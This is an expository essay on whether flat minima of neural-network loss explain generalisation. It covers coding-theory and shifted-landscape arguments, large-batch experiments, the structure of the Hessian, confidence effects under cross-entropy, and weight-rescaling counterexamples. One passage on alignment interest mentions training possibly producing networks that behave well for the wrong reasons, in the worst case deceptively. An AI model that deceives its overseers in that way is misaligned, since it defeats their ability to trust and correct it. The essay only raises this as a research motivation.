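# Basin broadness and neural network generalisation: the Hessian account and why it lost ground

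## Flat minima and why they were expected to generalise

A flat minimum of a neural network is a setting of its parameters where the network fits its training data well and still does so when the parameters change a little. Since the 1990s, some machine-learning researchers have suspected that networks at flat minima do better on new data. This idea has led to training methods, theorems and a long dispute over how to measure flatness. It was also popular for a time among people working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend.

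A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each of ten possible labels. Its parameters, or weights, are numbers, often many millions of them, that start out random and determine what the function computes. The training loss is a single number that measures how badly the outputs match the right answers on a fixed set of examples. Training is a search for parameters that make the loss small, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter and takes a step downhill.

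If a network had only two parameters, we could draw its training loss as a landscape, where each pair of parameter values is a point on the map and the loss is the height of the ground there. A minimum is a point from which no small change lowers the loss, and its basin is the surrounding region where the loss stays low. Real networks have the same kind of landscape in millions of dimensions, with a great many minima, many of which have about the same loss.

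A trained network needs to work on examples it has not seen. The test loss is the same measurement on fresh examples, and the generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss (or the same difference in error rates). Two minima can have equal training loss and very different gaps, so researchers hoped that the flatness of the loss surface around each minimum would indicate which one generalises better.

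### Turning shape into a number

At a minimum of a smooth loss the slope is zero in every direction, so the first thing that can distinguish two minima of equal height is how quickly the slope changes nearby. The Hessian records this. It is a square matrix $H$ with a row and a column for every parameter, and the entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the second derivative $\partial^2 L/\partial w_i \partial w_j$ of the training loss $L$. Close to a minimum $w^*$, a step $\delta$ raises the loss by approximately

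$$L(w^*+\delta)-L(w^*)\approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta .$$

A simple example is the two-parameter loss $L=\tfrac12(100\,w_1^2+w_2^2)$, whose Hessian has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A step of 0.1 from the minimum along $w_1$ raises the loss by 0.5, while the same step along $w_2$ raises it by 0.005. The contour lines are ellipses ten times as long as they are wide. Usually the axes of the ellipses do not line up with the parameter axes, but one can rotate the coordinates until they do, and the curvatures along the rotated axes are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. At a minimum none of them is negative. A large eigenvalue means the loss rises steeply in that direction, and an eigenvalue near zero means the parameters can change in that direction with almost no effect on the loss.

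The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a million eigenvalues, so calling a minimum "sharp" or "flat" requires some rule for reducing them to a single number. One common rule takes the largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the steepest direction, and another takes the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Sharpness can also be measured without the Hessian, by perturbing the parameters and seeing how far the loss rises, either for the worst step within some distance or on average over random steps. For very small steps, these measures reduce to the eigenvalue measures. The worst step of length $\rho$ raises the loss by $\tfrac12\rho^2$ times the largest eigenvalue, and a random step of that length raises it on average by $\tfrac12\rho^2$ times the trace divided by the number of parameters. For larger steps the quadratic approximation fails, and the result also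 depends on features of the basin that the Hessian does not contain.

Which of two minima counts as flatter can depend on how flatness is measured. Suppose two networks each have a million parameters. The first has a single Hessian eigenvalue of 100 and zeros otherwise, while the second has an eigenvalue of 0.001 in every direction. The first is 100,000 times sharper by the largest eigenvalue, but ten times flatter by the trace, which is 100 for the first and 1,000 for the second. Testing the claim that flat minima generalise therefore requires choosing a measure of flatness first.

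### Fewer bits per weight

The older of the two intuitive arguments comes from coding theory. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of parameter space where the error stays roughly constant. To make this computable they drew a box around the solution, with one edge per weight, and let each edge grow for as long as the network's outputs on the data barely changed. The half-length of an edge, $\Delta w_i$, is then the precision that the weight requires, and the number of bits needed to write down all the weights is, up to a constant,

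$$-\sum_i \log_2 \Delta w_i .$$

The sum is the negative logarithm of the box's volume, so a larger box means a shorter description. The coding scheme repeatedly halves the interval of possible values for a weight, recording a 1 or a 0 for the half that contains the weight, until the remaining interval fits inside the tolerance. A weight between −1 and 1 takes about ten bits to specify to within 1/1024, but only about two to specify to within 1/4.

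From there the argument runs:

1. At a flat minimum many weights can be well off their exact values before the outputs change noticeably.
2. A weight with that much tolerance takes few bits to write down.
3. A network whose weights take few bits is a simple network.
4. Of the networks that fit the training data, the simple ones do better on new data.

Getting from weight tolerance to a bit count is close to arithmetic. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had no proof that a simpler network would perform better on new data, and relied on the minimum description length principle for that step. In an appendix, they postulate a prior, a distribution of belief over which input-output functions the world is likely to present, under which the flat network is the most probable one. They list among their assumptions that this prior is "appropriate". They acknowledged that if every target function is equally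 likely, no algorithm can expect to beat one that merely reduces training error, but replied that the real world seems to favour problems with simple solutions. That assumption is sensible, but it concerns simple functions, whereas the bit count measures the precision of weights. They treat the two as the same when they call the network simple.

The tolerance concerns the network's outputs, a detail that later accounts tend to omit. The penalty Hochreiter and Schmidhuber derived depends on the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, not on the eigenvalues of the loss Hessian. They linked the two in practice, since their algorithm needs second derivatives to minimise the penalty, but their original paper did not define flatness as small Hessian eigenvalues.

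They added the penalty to the training loss, called the method flat minimum search and compared it with ordinary training. In the cleanest experiment, a network learned from 200 noisy examples to classify points by whether their x-coordinate exceeds zero. The noise makes an error rate below 9.27% impossible. Ten networks trained without the penalty had error rates 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum, while ten trained with it were at most 0.25 points above. On forecasts of the German stock index, the advantage varied widely. In one set-up, with 24 training examples, flat minimum search had a mean score of 43.62, barely above the 43.49 for weight decay, a standard penalty that shrinks weights. In another, the scores were 21.26 and 12.97.

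These networks were tiny, with at most twenty hidden units. In the noisy classification task, the flatness penalty also switched off every hidden unit but one. A network with one working unit has little capacity to memorise noise, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from flatness and how much from pruning.

### A landscape that shifts

The other argument needs no coding theory and is probably the one most people have in mind. The training examples are a sample, and a fresh sample from the same source would give a slightly different loss landscape. Suppose the difference is a small sideways shift, so that the test loss has valleys of the same shape and depth in slightly different places. Training leaves the network at the bottom of the training valley, which is slightly away from the bottom of the test valley. If the valley is gently sloped, the test loss there is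 only slightly higher. With the curvatures from the earlier example, a shift of 0.1 raises the test loss by 0.5 where the curvature is 100 and by 0.005 where it is 1.

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, argued that the loss's sensitivity at a sharp minimum harms performance on new data, and illustrated the claim with a conceptual sketch. They were right to call the sketch hypothetical, since it assumes that the test loss is a shifted copy of the training loss and that flat and sharp valleys shift by the same distance.

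The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that both valleys shift by the same distance. Suppose that fresh data instead add the same slight tilt to both valleys, a slope of $g=1$. A tilt moves the bottom of a valley with curvature $h$ by $g/h$, so the bottom of the flat valley moves by 1 and the bottom of the sharp one by only 0.01. The loss at the old bottom is then $g^2/2h$ above the loss at the new one, or 0.5 in the flat valley and 0.005 in the sharp valley. If the new bottoms are equally deep, the network in the flat valley now has the higher loss. Real data may well do something in between, with stronger tilts in the directions where the curvature is larger, but this has to be established from data rather than from a drawing of two valleys.

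### Small batches and large ones

Flat minima were a minority interest until an experiment on a practical problem turned them into a research programme. Computing the slope of the loss over the whole training set takes a lot of computation, so practitioners estimate it at each step from a random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent. They like large batches because many processors can share the work. However, they had noticed that networks trained on large batches often did worse on test data, even though they fitted the training data just as well.

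Keskar and colleagues trained six networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), speech (TIMIT) and small photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They trained each network with small batches of 256 examples and with large batches containing 10% of the training set, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR-10. All runs used Adam, a popular variant of stochastic gradient descent, and continued until the loss stopped improving. They trained each configuration five times from different random starts.

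Their sharpness measure is of the worst-case kind. It allows each weight $x_i$ to move by up to $\epsilon(|x_i|+1)$, searches that box for the highest loss and reports the rise as a percentage of one plus the original loss. For small $\epsilon$ the value is related to the largest Hessian eigenvalue, which was too costly to compute directly. The search itself was rough, ten iterations of a standard optimiser. The averages for $\epsilon=0.001$ were:

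| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
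| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

Training accuracy was above 98% in every case. Keskar and colleagues call the large-batch regime's shortfall in test accuracy the "generalization gap", which differs from the test-minus-training gap defined above. On all six networks, the large-batch solution was less accurate on test data than the small-batch one and between about 9 and 220 times as sharp. When they restricted the search to random 100-dimensional slices of parameter space, it was still at least ten times as sharp. Near a large-batch solution, the loss rose steeply only within a small subspace, perhaps 5% of the whole, and was fairly flat elsewhere.

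They attributed this to noise in the gradient. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the slope, and the noise pushes the network out of narrow basins until it reaches one too wide to leave. A large batch gives a more accurate estimate, so the network stays in the first basin it enters. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had believed nearly the opposite about ordinary training. They warned that conventional gradient descent moves away from flat regions, which was why they built a special algorithm to find them.

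Some of the follow-up experiments fit the noise explanation well. Keskar and colleagues trained a network on small batches for 100 epochs (passes through the data), saved a copy after each one, and then continued training every copy with large batches. Copies from the first few epochs ended up sharp and inaccurate, while later copies ended up flat and accurate. This is consistent with small-batch training having already found the broad basin, leaving large-batch training only to descend to the minimum. Small-batch solutions were also 3 to 10 times as far from the starting point as large-batch ones.

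The paper's main observation is that large-batch networks generalise poorly because they converge to sharp minima, but its measurements do not establish this causal link. Across networks, a larger increase in sharpness did not always come with a larger drop in accuracy. For the MNIST network, sharpness rose more than 160-fold and accuracy fell by 0.22 points, while for the shallow CIFAR-100 network, sharpness rose about ninefold and accuracy fell by 3.13 points.

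A result in the appendix is harder to reconcile with the claim that flatness causes good generalisation. Keskar and colleagues tried to improve large-batch training with data augmentation, adding shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of the images. On CIFAR-10, the deep network then reached 90.26% accuracy with large batches and 89.82% with small ones, a difference well within the noise. The large-batch network's sharpness was still 469, some fifty times that of the small-batch network trained without augmentation (they left out the augmented small-batch values, remarking that these were similar). They correctly concluded that augmentation had not cured the sharpness, but the result also shows that a sharp minimum can generalise as well as a flat one.

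Others soon questioned whether large batches were to blame at all. In *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), Hoffer and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to the small number of updates. With 50,000 training images, a batch of 256 gives about 195 updates per epoch, while a batch of 5,000 gives ten. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), they could eliminate the drop completely by adjusting the number of updates. The survey also describes work by Goyal and colleagues, who trained on ImageNet, a far larger image collection, with batches of up to 8,192 and lost no accuracy. They raised the step size in proportion to the batch size, reaching the larger step size gradually at the start of training. The accuracy penalty that Keskar and colleagues had tried to explain therefore depended on the training recipe. Their finding that solutions with similar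 training loss can differ enormously in sharpness does not depend on whether the penalty is unavoidable.

### Into alignment writing, and partly out again

Alignment researchers were interested in broad basins for another reason. Many different networks can fit the same training data, and some of them might behave well in training for the wrong reasons, in the worst case deceptively. If training tends to land in broad basins simply because they take up more of parameter space, then knowing what makes a basin broad would help predict which of these networks training is likely to produce. Whether training does favour broad basins for this reason was disputed, and still is.

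*Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (Hebbar, 2022) is a central text of that period, published on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. Hebbar wrote it in SERI MATS, a training programme for newcomers to alignment research, with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger as his mentor. It attributes flat basins to networks that discard information distinguishing one training input from another. In such networks, the gradients of the outputs on different inputs tend to become linearly dependent. The training examples then constrain fewer directions in parameter space, leaving more of them free. Hebbar wrote that he did not know how this kind of information loss relates to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. The description-length argument of 1997 also left unclear how room in weight space relates to the simplicity of the function.

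On 25 April 2024 a pseudonymous writer, tailcalled, posted *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* on the forum LessWrong. The writer recalled a period when "everyone was really into basin broadness" as a measure of generalisation and said that this had "mostly stopped being fashionable". They had lost interest because they thought the interesting part of the Hessian was the derivative of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, which can be studied directly. The post is weak evidence about the whole field, since it is short and gives one person's impression, and the writer regretted how little anyone had written on the subject. One reader disagreed, citing singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models whose Hessians have zero eigenvalues, and called the broad-basin intuition "broadly correct" but in need of heavy caveats.

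Machine learning researchers never stopped looking for flat minima. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (Takeishi, 2026) applies the idea to models that combine a scientific equation, such as that of a damped pendulum with unknown friction and frequency, with a neural network. The network is flexible enough to fit the data whatever values the equation takes, so researchers cannot determine the friction from the fit alone. Takeishi proposes that only a finely tuned network could compensate for a wrong value, and that such a network would sit in a sharp minimum. The method therefore searches for solutions where the loss is flat with respect to the network's weights, using a variant of sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that penalises high loss at nearby points.

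Takeishi justifies this with the description-length argument, which was almost thirty years old by then, but concedes that the benefit "cannot be automatically guaranteed for all problem settings" without further assumptions about the data and the model. He also says that his aim is different from generalisation, because the correct friction does not necessarily give the best predictions.

So it is not obvious what anyone abandoned. A researcher can use flatness as a training target, as Takeishi does, without believing that it explains why ordinary networks generalise. The reply on LessWrong drops curvature as the measure of a basin but keeps the concept of a basin. More narrowly, tailcalled gave up examining the Hessian of a trained network's loss to learn how the network will generalise. Whether giving that up was a mistake depends first on what the Hessian contains.

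## What the Hessian of the loss contains

A parameter affects the training loss only by changing the network's outputs. The chain rule therefore splits the Hessian into a sum of two matrices, one built from the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters and the other from the second derivatives. The two matrices behave differently during training, and the loss can become flatter because either one shrinks.

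### Two terms from the chain rule

Consider one training example and a network with a single output $f$, so that the loss is $\ell(f)$. Its slope with respect to the parameter $w_j$ is $\ell'(f)\,\partial f/\partial w_j$. Both factors depend on the parameters, so differentiating again requires the product rule:

$$\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial w_j\,\partial w_k}=\ell''(f)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_k}+\ell'(f)\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w_j\,\partial w_k}.$$

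For a whole training set, the parameter Jacobian $J$ collects the first derivatives. It has a row for each output on each example and a column for each parameter. With $n$ examples the Hessian becomes

$$H=\frac1n\,J^\top C J+\frac1n\sum_a r_a\,\nabla^2 f_a ,$$

where $a$ runs over all the rows of $J$, $C$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and $r_a$ is the first derivative of the loss with respect to the output $f_a$. The product $J^\top C J$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix. The sum goes by several names, and "residual term" describes it well enough, since it weights each output's second derivatives by the error that remains. For the squared loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$, $C$ is the identity matrix and $r_a$ is simply the prediction minus the target.

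A network with two parameters is enough to see both matrices at work. Let $f=w_1w_2x$, and train it to output 1 when $x=1$. Then

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}w_2^2&w_1w_2\\ w_1w_2&w_1^2\end{pmatrix}+(w_1w_2-1)\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

At $w_1=w_2=0.5$ the output is 0.25 and the error is −0.75. The Gauss-Newton matrix has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0, the residual term has 0.75 and −0.75, and the full Hessian has 0.75 and −0.25. At $w_1=w_2=1$ the network fits the example exactly, so the residual term is zero and the full Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0.

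The same thing happens at any interpolating minimum with squared loss. Every error is zero, so the residual term vanishes however strongly the outputs curve, and the Hessian reduces to $J^\top J/n$. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian Component Explains Mysteries in Sharpness Regularization*, note that the Gauss-Newton matrix is the Hessian one would get by replacing the network with its linear approximation at that point. In this case tailcalled was right that the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights determine the whole Hessian. Hebbar's argument about information loss relies on the same fact, since linearly dependent gradients lower the rank of $J$ and give $J^\top J$ more zero eigenvalues. (The non-zero ones are also the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel $JJ^\top$.)

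At a minimum where some error remains, the residual term can be zero but doesn't have to be. Suppose two identical inputs have the labels 0 and 1. The best output is 0.5, the errors are 0.5 and −0.5, and their contributions to the residual term cancel. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, argued that one can ignore the residual term late in training if the errors are uncorrelated with the second derivatives of the outputs. Being at a minimum does not guarantee this, because it only ensures that the errors, weighted by the *first* derivatives, sum to zero.

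Most classifiers use cross-entropy instead of squared loss. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. With two classes, that probability is $s=1/(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the network's score in favour of the correct class. The first derivative of the loss with respect to $m$ is $-(1-s)$, and the second is $s(1-s)$. The error, $1-s$, therefore reaches zero only at an infinite margin. As the margin grows, the second derivative, which is the factor in the Gauss-Newton matrix, shrinks as fast as the error, because their ratio, $s$, approaches 1. A good fit therefore makes both matrices small without making the residual term small relative to the Gauss-Newton matrix. The exception is a model whose outputs are linear in its parameters, which has no residual term.

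### Many flat directions and a few steep ones

Sagun and colleagues computed Hessians exactly, which limited them to small networks, often with only a few thousand parameters. Most of the eigenvalues formed a bulk near zero, and a few outliers were far larger. The bulk is expected from the form of the Gauss-Newton matrix. For a network with one output, $J$ has one row per training example, so with $M$ parameters and $n$ examples the Gauss-Newton matrix has at least $M-n$ zero eigenvalues. Most directions are flat because the network has more parameters than the data can determine, whether or not the network generalises.

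They then changed the data and the network separately. On artificial data with between 2 and 50 clusters, each a separate class, they found about as many outliers as classes. When they kept 1,000 MNIST digits fixed and increased the hidden units from 10 to 70, the large eigenvalues barely changed and the bulk grew. The match between outliers and classes is loose, however, because the number of outliers depends on where one draws the line between them and the bulk. For one network trained on 20 classes, one counting rule gave 4 outliers and two others gave 21.

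Larger networks show much the same pattern. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, studied VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters. Its Hessian has nearly 800 trillion entries, so he used the Lanczos algorithm, which estimates eigenvalues from products of the matrix with vectors, without storing the matrix itself. He again found a bulk and about as many outliers as classes. He traced the outliers to a component of the Gauss-Newton matrix built from the average gradient of each class. When he subtracted this component, the outliers disappeared. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) adds that outliers are smaller and fewer, or absent, at the start of training and in networks deliberately trained to predict at random. So the steep directions reflect what the network has learned about the classes.

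Recent measurements have extended the method without changing the overall picture. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports nine outliers in an image classifier, the largest about 62,000 times the size of the bulk. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) estimates spectra for open language models with up to 100 billion parameters. It approximates each product $Hv$ by computing the gradient a short step forward and a short step back along $v$, then dividing the difference between the two gradients by the distance between the points. It also reports that a common shortcut, treating the Hessian as a set of separate blocks, can produce errors as large as the matrix itself.

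Sagun and colleagues and Papyan disagree about the residual term. The Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues when the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared loss and cross-entropy are, so any negative eigenvalue of the full Hessian must come from the residual term. Sagun and colleagues found negative eigenvalues even after long training, but these were orders of magnitude smaller than the outliers, and they took this as evidence that the residual term hardly matters. However, a term can be tiny compared with the outliers and still account for most of the bulk. Papyan measured the two matrices separately and found that the residual term supplied most of the bulk and was "never negligible". On CIFAR-10, the Gauss-Newton matrix grew until the training error stopped falling quickly, then shrank until it was negligible next to the residual term. Papyan trained with cross-entropy, so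 there was no reason to expect the residual term to become negligible, but the ratio of the two factors does not explain why it became the larger term.

The negative eigenvalues mean that training usually stops at a point that is not strictly a minimum. Whether they appear also depends on the data used to estimate the Hessian. *HessFormer* (2025) examined the Pythia language models, whose training data are public. The negative eigenvalues disappeared as the estimate used more of that data. When the estimate used a dataset that the models had not trained on, large negative eigenvalues remained regardless of the amount of data.

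Like Keskar and colleagues, Sagun and colleagues found larger outliers after large-batch training, but they doubted that large and small batches lead to separate basins. They trained a plain version of the image network AlexNet on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps with batches of 1,000, and then for another 25,000 steps with batches of 32. Test accuracy rose by about one percentage point, and they found no loss barrier along the straight line between the weights at the end of each phase. Because the small-batch run started where the large-batch run had finished, this result is weak evidence about networks trained independently, but it shows that solutions with different curvature and test accuracy can share one basin.

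### What the residual term does to a sharpness penalty

Because the residual term vanishes at interpolation, many studies and optimisers leave it out. Dauphin and colleagues found that this can give the wrong answer for training methods that penalise sharpness. One such method, the gradient penalty, adds $\rho\|\nabla L\|$ to the loss, where $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. To minimise this, gradient descent has to compute $H\nabla L/\|\nabla L\|$ at every step, where $H$ includes the residual term.

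How much information the residual term carries depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. The widely used ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Its graph is two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it is undefined and software sets it to zero. The residual term therefore has zeros on its diagonal, as in the two-parameter example. GELU has a similar shape but is smooth, and its second derivative is not zero everywhere.

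Dauphin and colleagues trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet with ReLU and with GELU activations. Without a gradient penalty, both versions reached 76.8% test accuracy. As they strengthened the penalty up to $\rho=0.1$, the GELU network improved and the ReLU network got worse.

ReLU and GELU differ in other ways, so they also tested the effect of the second derivative on its own. They kept ReLU and its first derivative, but substituted a narrow bell curve for its second derivative in the calculation. The penalty then worked almost as well as it did with GELU. When they replaced GELU's second derivative with zero, the network did about as badly as with ReLU. Neither change affected the network's outputs or ordinary gradients, only the second-order information reaching the penalty. This is strong evidence that the residual term matters for gradient penalties, at least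 in this set-up.

Dauphin and colleagues also experimented with weight noise, which is random noise added to the weights during training. To second order, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds $\tfrac12\sigma^2$ times the trace of the Hessian to the expected loss. An analysis from 1995 had dropped the residual term from that trace. Dauphin and colleagues compared weight noise with explicit penalties on the trace of the full Hessian and on the trace of the Gauss-Newton matrix alone. Penalising the Gauss-Newton trace improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.6%, while weight noise and penalising the full trace brought little improvement. They conclude that the residual term helps when it is used to compute the update, but minimising it directly is harmful.

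This explanation fits GELU better than ReLU. In a ReLU network, if the residual term has a zero diagonal, its trace is zero and the two trace penalties should be equal on average. Any difference between them would then have to come from how they are estimated. Dauphin and colleagues used a single random draw per step and report that a second draw made no difference for the full trace.

Sharpness-aware minimisation worked with both activations. It steps to a nearby point and computes the gradient there, so it can capture the effect of crossing a ReLU corner, which the Hessian at a single point misses. Two methods meant to reduce sharpness can therefore affect the same network differently.

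### Confidence flattens the loss

The middle factor of the Gauss-Newton matrix, between the two copies of $J$, is the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. This factor is constant for squared loss, but for cross-entropy it depends on how confident the network is. The simplest case is a logistic classifier, which computes a weighted sum of its input features and turns it into a probability $s$. Because the sum is linear in the weights, the Hessian is the average of $s(1-s)\,xx^\top$ over the training inputs $x$.

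| Margin | Probability of the correct class, $s$ | Loss | Curvature factor, $s(1-s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

Suppose every training example has a margin of 2. Multiplying all the weights by five raises every margin to 10 and makes every eigenvalue of the Hessian about 2,300 times smaller. The solution is then much flatter as measured by either the largest eigenvalue or the trace, but every classification stays the same. The predicted probabilities do change, whereas rescaling weights between layers can leave the whole function unchanged.

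The test loss may even increase. Suppose that the classifier gets 95% of the test examples right with a margin of 2 and the other 5% wrong with a margin of −2. The change raises the test loss from 0.227 to 0.5 and the generalisation gap from 0.1 to 0.5, because the classifier now makes its mistakes with very high confidence. The error rate stays at 5%, so the flatter solution has five times the gap in loss but the same gap in error rate.

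A logistic classifier that gets every training example right has no minimum at any finite setting of its weights, because scaling up the weights always lowers the loss. Its measured sharpness therefore depends on when training stopped.

With more than two classes, the curvature factor becomes the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$, where $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities. It shrinks as the network puts all its probability on one label, whether or not that label is right. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, found that this affects real training. They split the sharpness-reducing part of the update into a contribution from the Gauss-Newton matrix and one from the residual term. In image classifiers, the two were similar in size for most of training. In language models, the Gauss-Newton contribution dominated,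 which leaves overconfidence as an easy way to lower sharpness. Sharpness-aware minimisation usually did worse on validation data in language models than AdamW, a standard optimiser, despite using more computation per step. A version that kept only the residual contribution did better than AdamW, which supports their explanation.

### Sharper networks that generalise better

If confident networks are flat, keeping their weights small should make them sharper. L2 regularisation, a form of weight decay, keeps the weights small, and practitioners use it because it usually improves accuracy on new data. In *Flatness is a False Friend*, Granziol (2020) therefore predicted that L2 regularisation would produce solutions that are sharper and also generalise better. He argues that, at low cross-entropy loss, the Hessian behaves like a polynomial in the weights multiplied by an exponential that tends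 to zero as the weights grow. The exponential eventually shrinks faster than the polynomial grows, so the Hessian shrinks too.

He tested this by training the same networks with and without L2 regularisation. He measured both the largest eigenvalue and the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Because the eigenvalues are squared, positive and negative curvatures do not cancel.

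| Network and data | Accuracy on held-out data, without L2 → with L2 | Sharpness measure | Without L2 → with L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 93.48% → 94.08% | Largest eigenvalue | 12.26 → 15.84 |
| One hidden layer, MNIST | 94.4% → 96.7% | Frobenius norm | 0.12 → 0.16 |
| PreResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 73.12% → 77.36% | Frobenius norm | 0.00005 → 0.003 |

The logistic result is the weakest of the three because its difference of 0.6 percentage points amounts to only 30 of the 5,000 validation images. The deeper networks show larger effects. In a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-100, regularisation doubled the Frobenius norm while reducing the gap between test and training loss from 1.89 to 1.57. In a wide residual network with 36.5 million parameters, it raised accuracy by more than five percentage points and increased the largest eigenvalue almost 30-fold.

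That factor of 30 also depends on whether the wide network's batch normalisation is in training or evaluation mode. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside the network, using the current batch's statistics during training and fixed averages during evaluation. When Granziol measured the Hessian in evaluation mode, the largest eigenvalue of the regularised network was nearly 1,000 times that of the unregularised one.

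These comparisons may confound flatness with training loss. L2 regularisation keeps the training loss from approaching zero, and with cross-entropy a higher loss tends to bring more curvature. Flatness might therefore still predict generalisation among networks with equal training loss. Granziol's comparison of two optimisers comes closer to testing this, because both use some form of weight regularisation. He trained VGG-16, another image classifier, on CIFAR-100 with stochastic gradient descent and with Gadam, a variant of Adam that averages the weights over training. Training accuracy was 99.64% with stochastic gradient descent and 99.81% with Gadam. Gadam generalised better, although its largest Hessian eigenvalue was 30 times larger according to the abstract and 40 times larger according to the main text. However, similar accuracy does not imply equal loss, and the two methods regularise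 the weights differently, so the scale of the weights may again explain part of the difference.

Granziol concludes that researchers should abandon the trace, the Frobenius norm and the largest eigenvalue when they study generalisation. His experiments do show that these measures cannot be used in general to rank networks trained with cross-entropy under different recipes. But the experiments do not cover squared loss, where the curvature factor stays constant, or measures that correct for the size of the weights. For cross-entropy, a fair test of flatness would at least need to compare networks with similar training loss and confidence.

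## Rescaling the weights changes flatness but not the function

Even matching for loss and confidence is not enough. Two networks can give identical outputs on every input, and therefore have the same loss and the same confidence, while one is thousands of times sharper than the other. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed how to build such pairs from any ReLU network:

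1. Multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by a positive constant $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$.
2. Multiply all the weights of one layer by $\alpha$. The layer's outputs grow by the same factor.
3. Divide the weights of the next layer by $\alpha$. The two changes cancel, so the network computes the same function as before.
4. The network is now at a different point in parameter space. Curvatures with respect to the first layer's weights are $\alpha^2$ times smaller and those with respect to the second layer's weights $\alpha^2$ times larger.

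The smallest example is the two-weight network from the previous section with a ReLU added, $f(x)=b\,\mathrm{relu}(ax)$ with $a>0$. The training example is again $x=1$, $y=1$, so the loss is $L=\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. Every pair of weights with $ab=1$ fits the example exactly, and all these pairs compute the same function. The Hessian at such a point is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}b^2&1\\1&a^2\end{pmatrix},$$

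with eigenvalues 0 and $a^2+b^2$. The zero belongs to the direction along the curve $ab=1$, where nothing changes. The other eigenvalue is 2 at $(1,1)$ and 100.01 at $(10,\,0.1)$.

Dinh and colleagues proved general versions of this for several measures of flatness. Any minimum with a non-zero Hessian can be rescaled, without changing the function, so that the Hessian's largest eigenvalue exceeds any chosen number. The trace is at least as large as that eigenvalue. A measure that tolerates a few steep directions has the same problem in deeper networks. If the Hessian has $r$ non-zero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has $m$ weights, rescaling can make at least $r-m$ of them arbitrarily large, though this guarantees nothing when $r$ is below $m$.

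Worst-case sharpness fails because rescaling can bring a whole layer close to zero. At $(0.01,\,100)$, a step of length 0.01 can set the first weight to zero and raise the loss from 0 to 0.5. The worst step of that length from $(1,1)$ raises it by about 0.0001. Keskar and colleagues let each weight move by up to $\epsilon(|x_i|+1)$. The added 1 lets a small enough weight reach zero; without it, the measure would have allowed only proportional changes and rescaling would not have affected it. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem for the variant that searches only a random subspace.

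Volume fails as a measure of flatness in the opposite way, because it makes all minima equally flat. In the two-weight network, the region of low loss is a band around the curve $ab=1$. Its width shrinks only as $1/a$ as $a$ grows, so its area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues proved that every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer has a low-loss region of infinite volume, provided neither layer is all zeros.

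### What the argument refutes

Generalisation depends only on the function a network computes, but raw sharpness also depends on how the weights are scaled. Any minimum that generalises well can be rescaled into a sharp one that computes the same function and so generalises equally well. A large Hessian eigenvalue therefore does not by itself imply poor performance on new data.

Rescaling can make this network arbitrarily sharp but not arbitrarily flat, because $a^2+b^2$ is at least 2 when $ab=1$. A flat minimum therefore shows that its function has a flat version, but a sharp minimum may just be a badly scaled version of a flat one.

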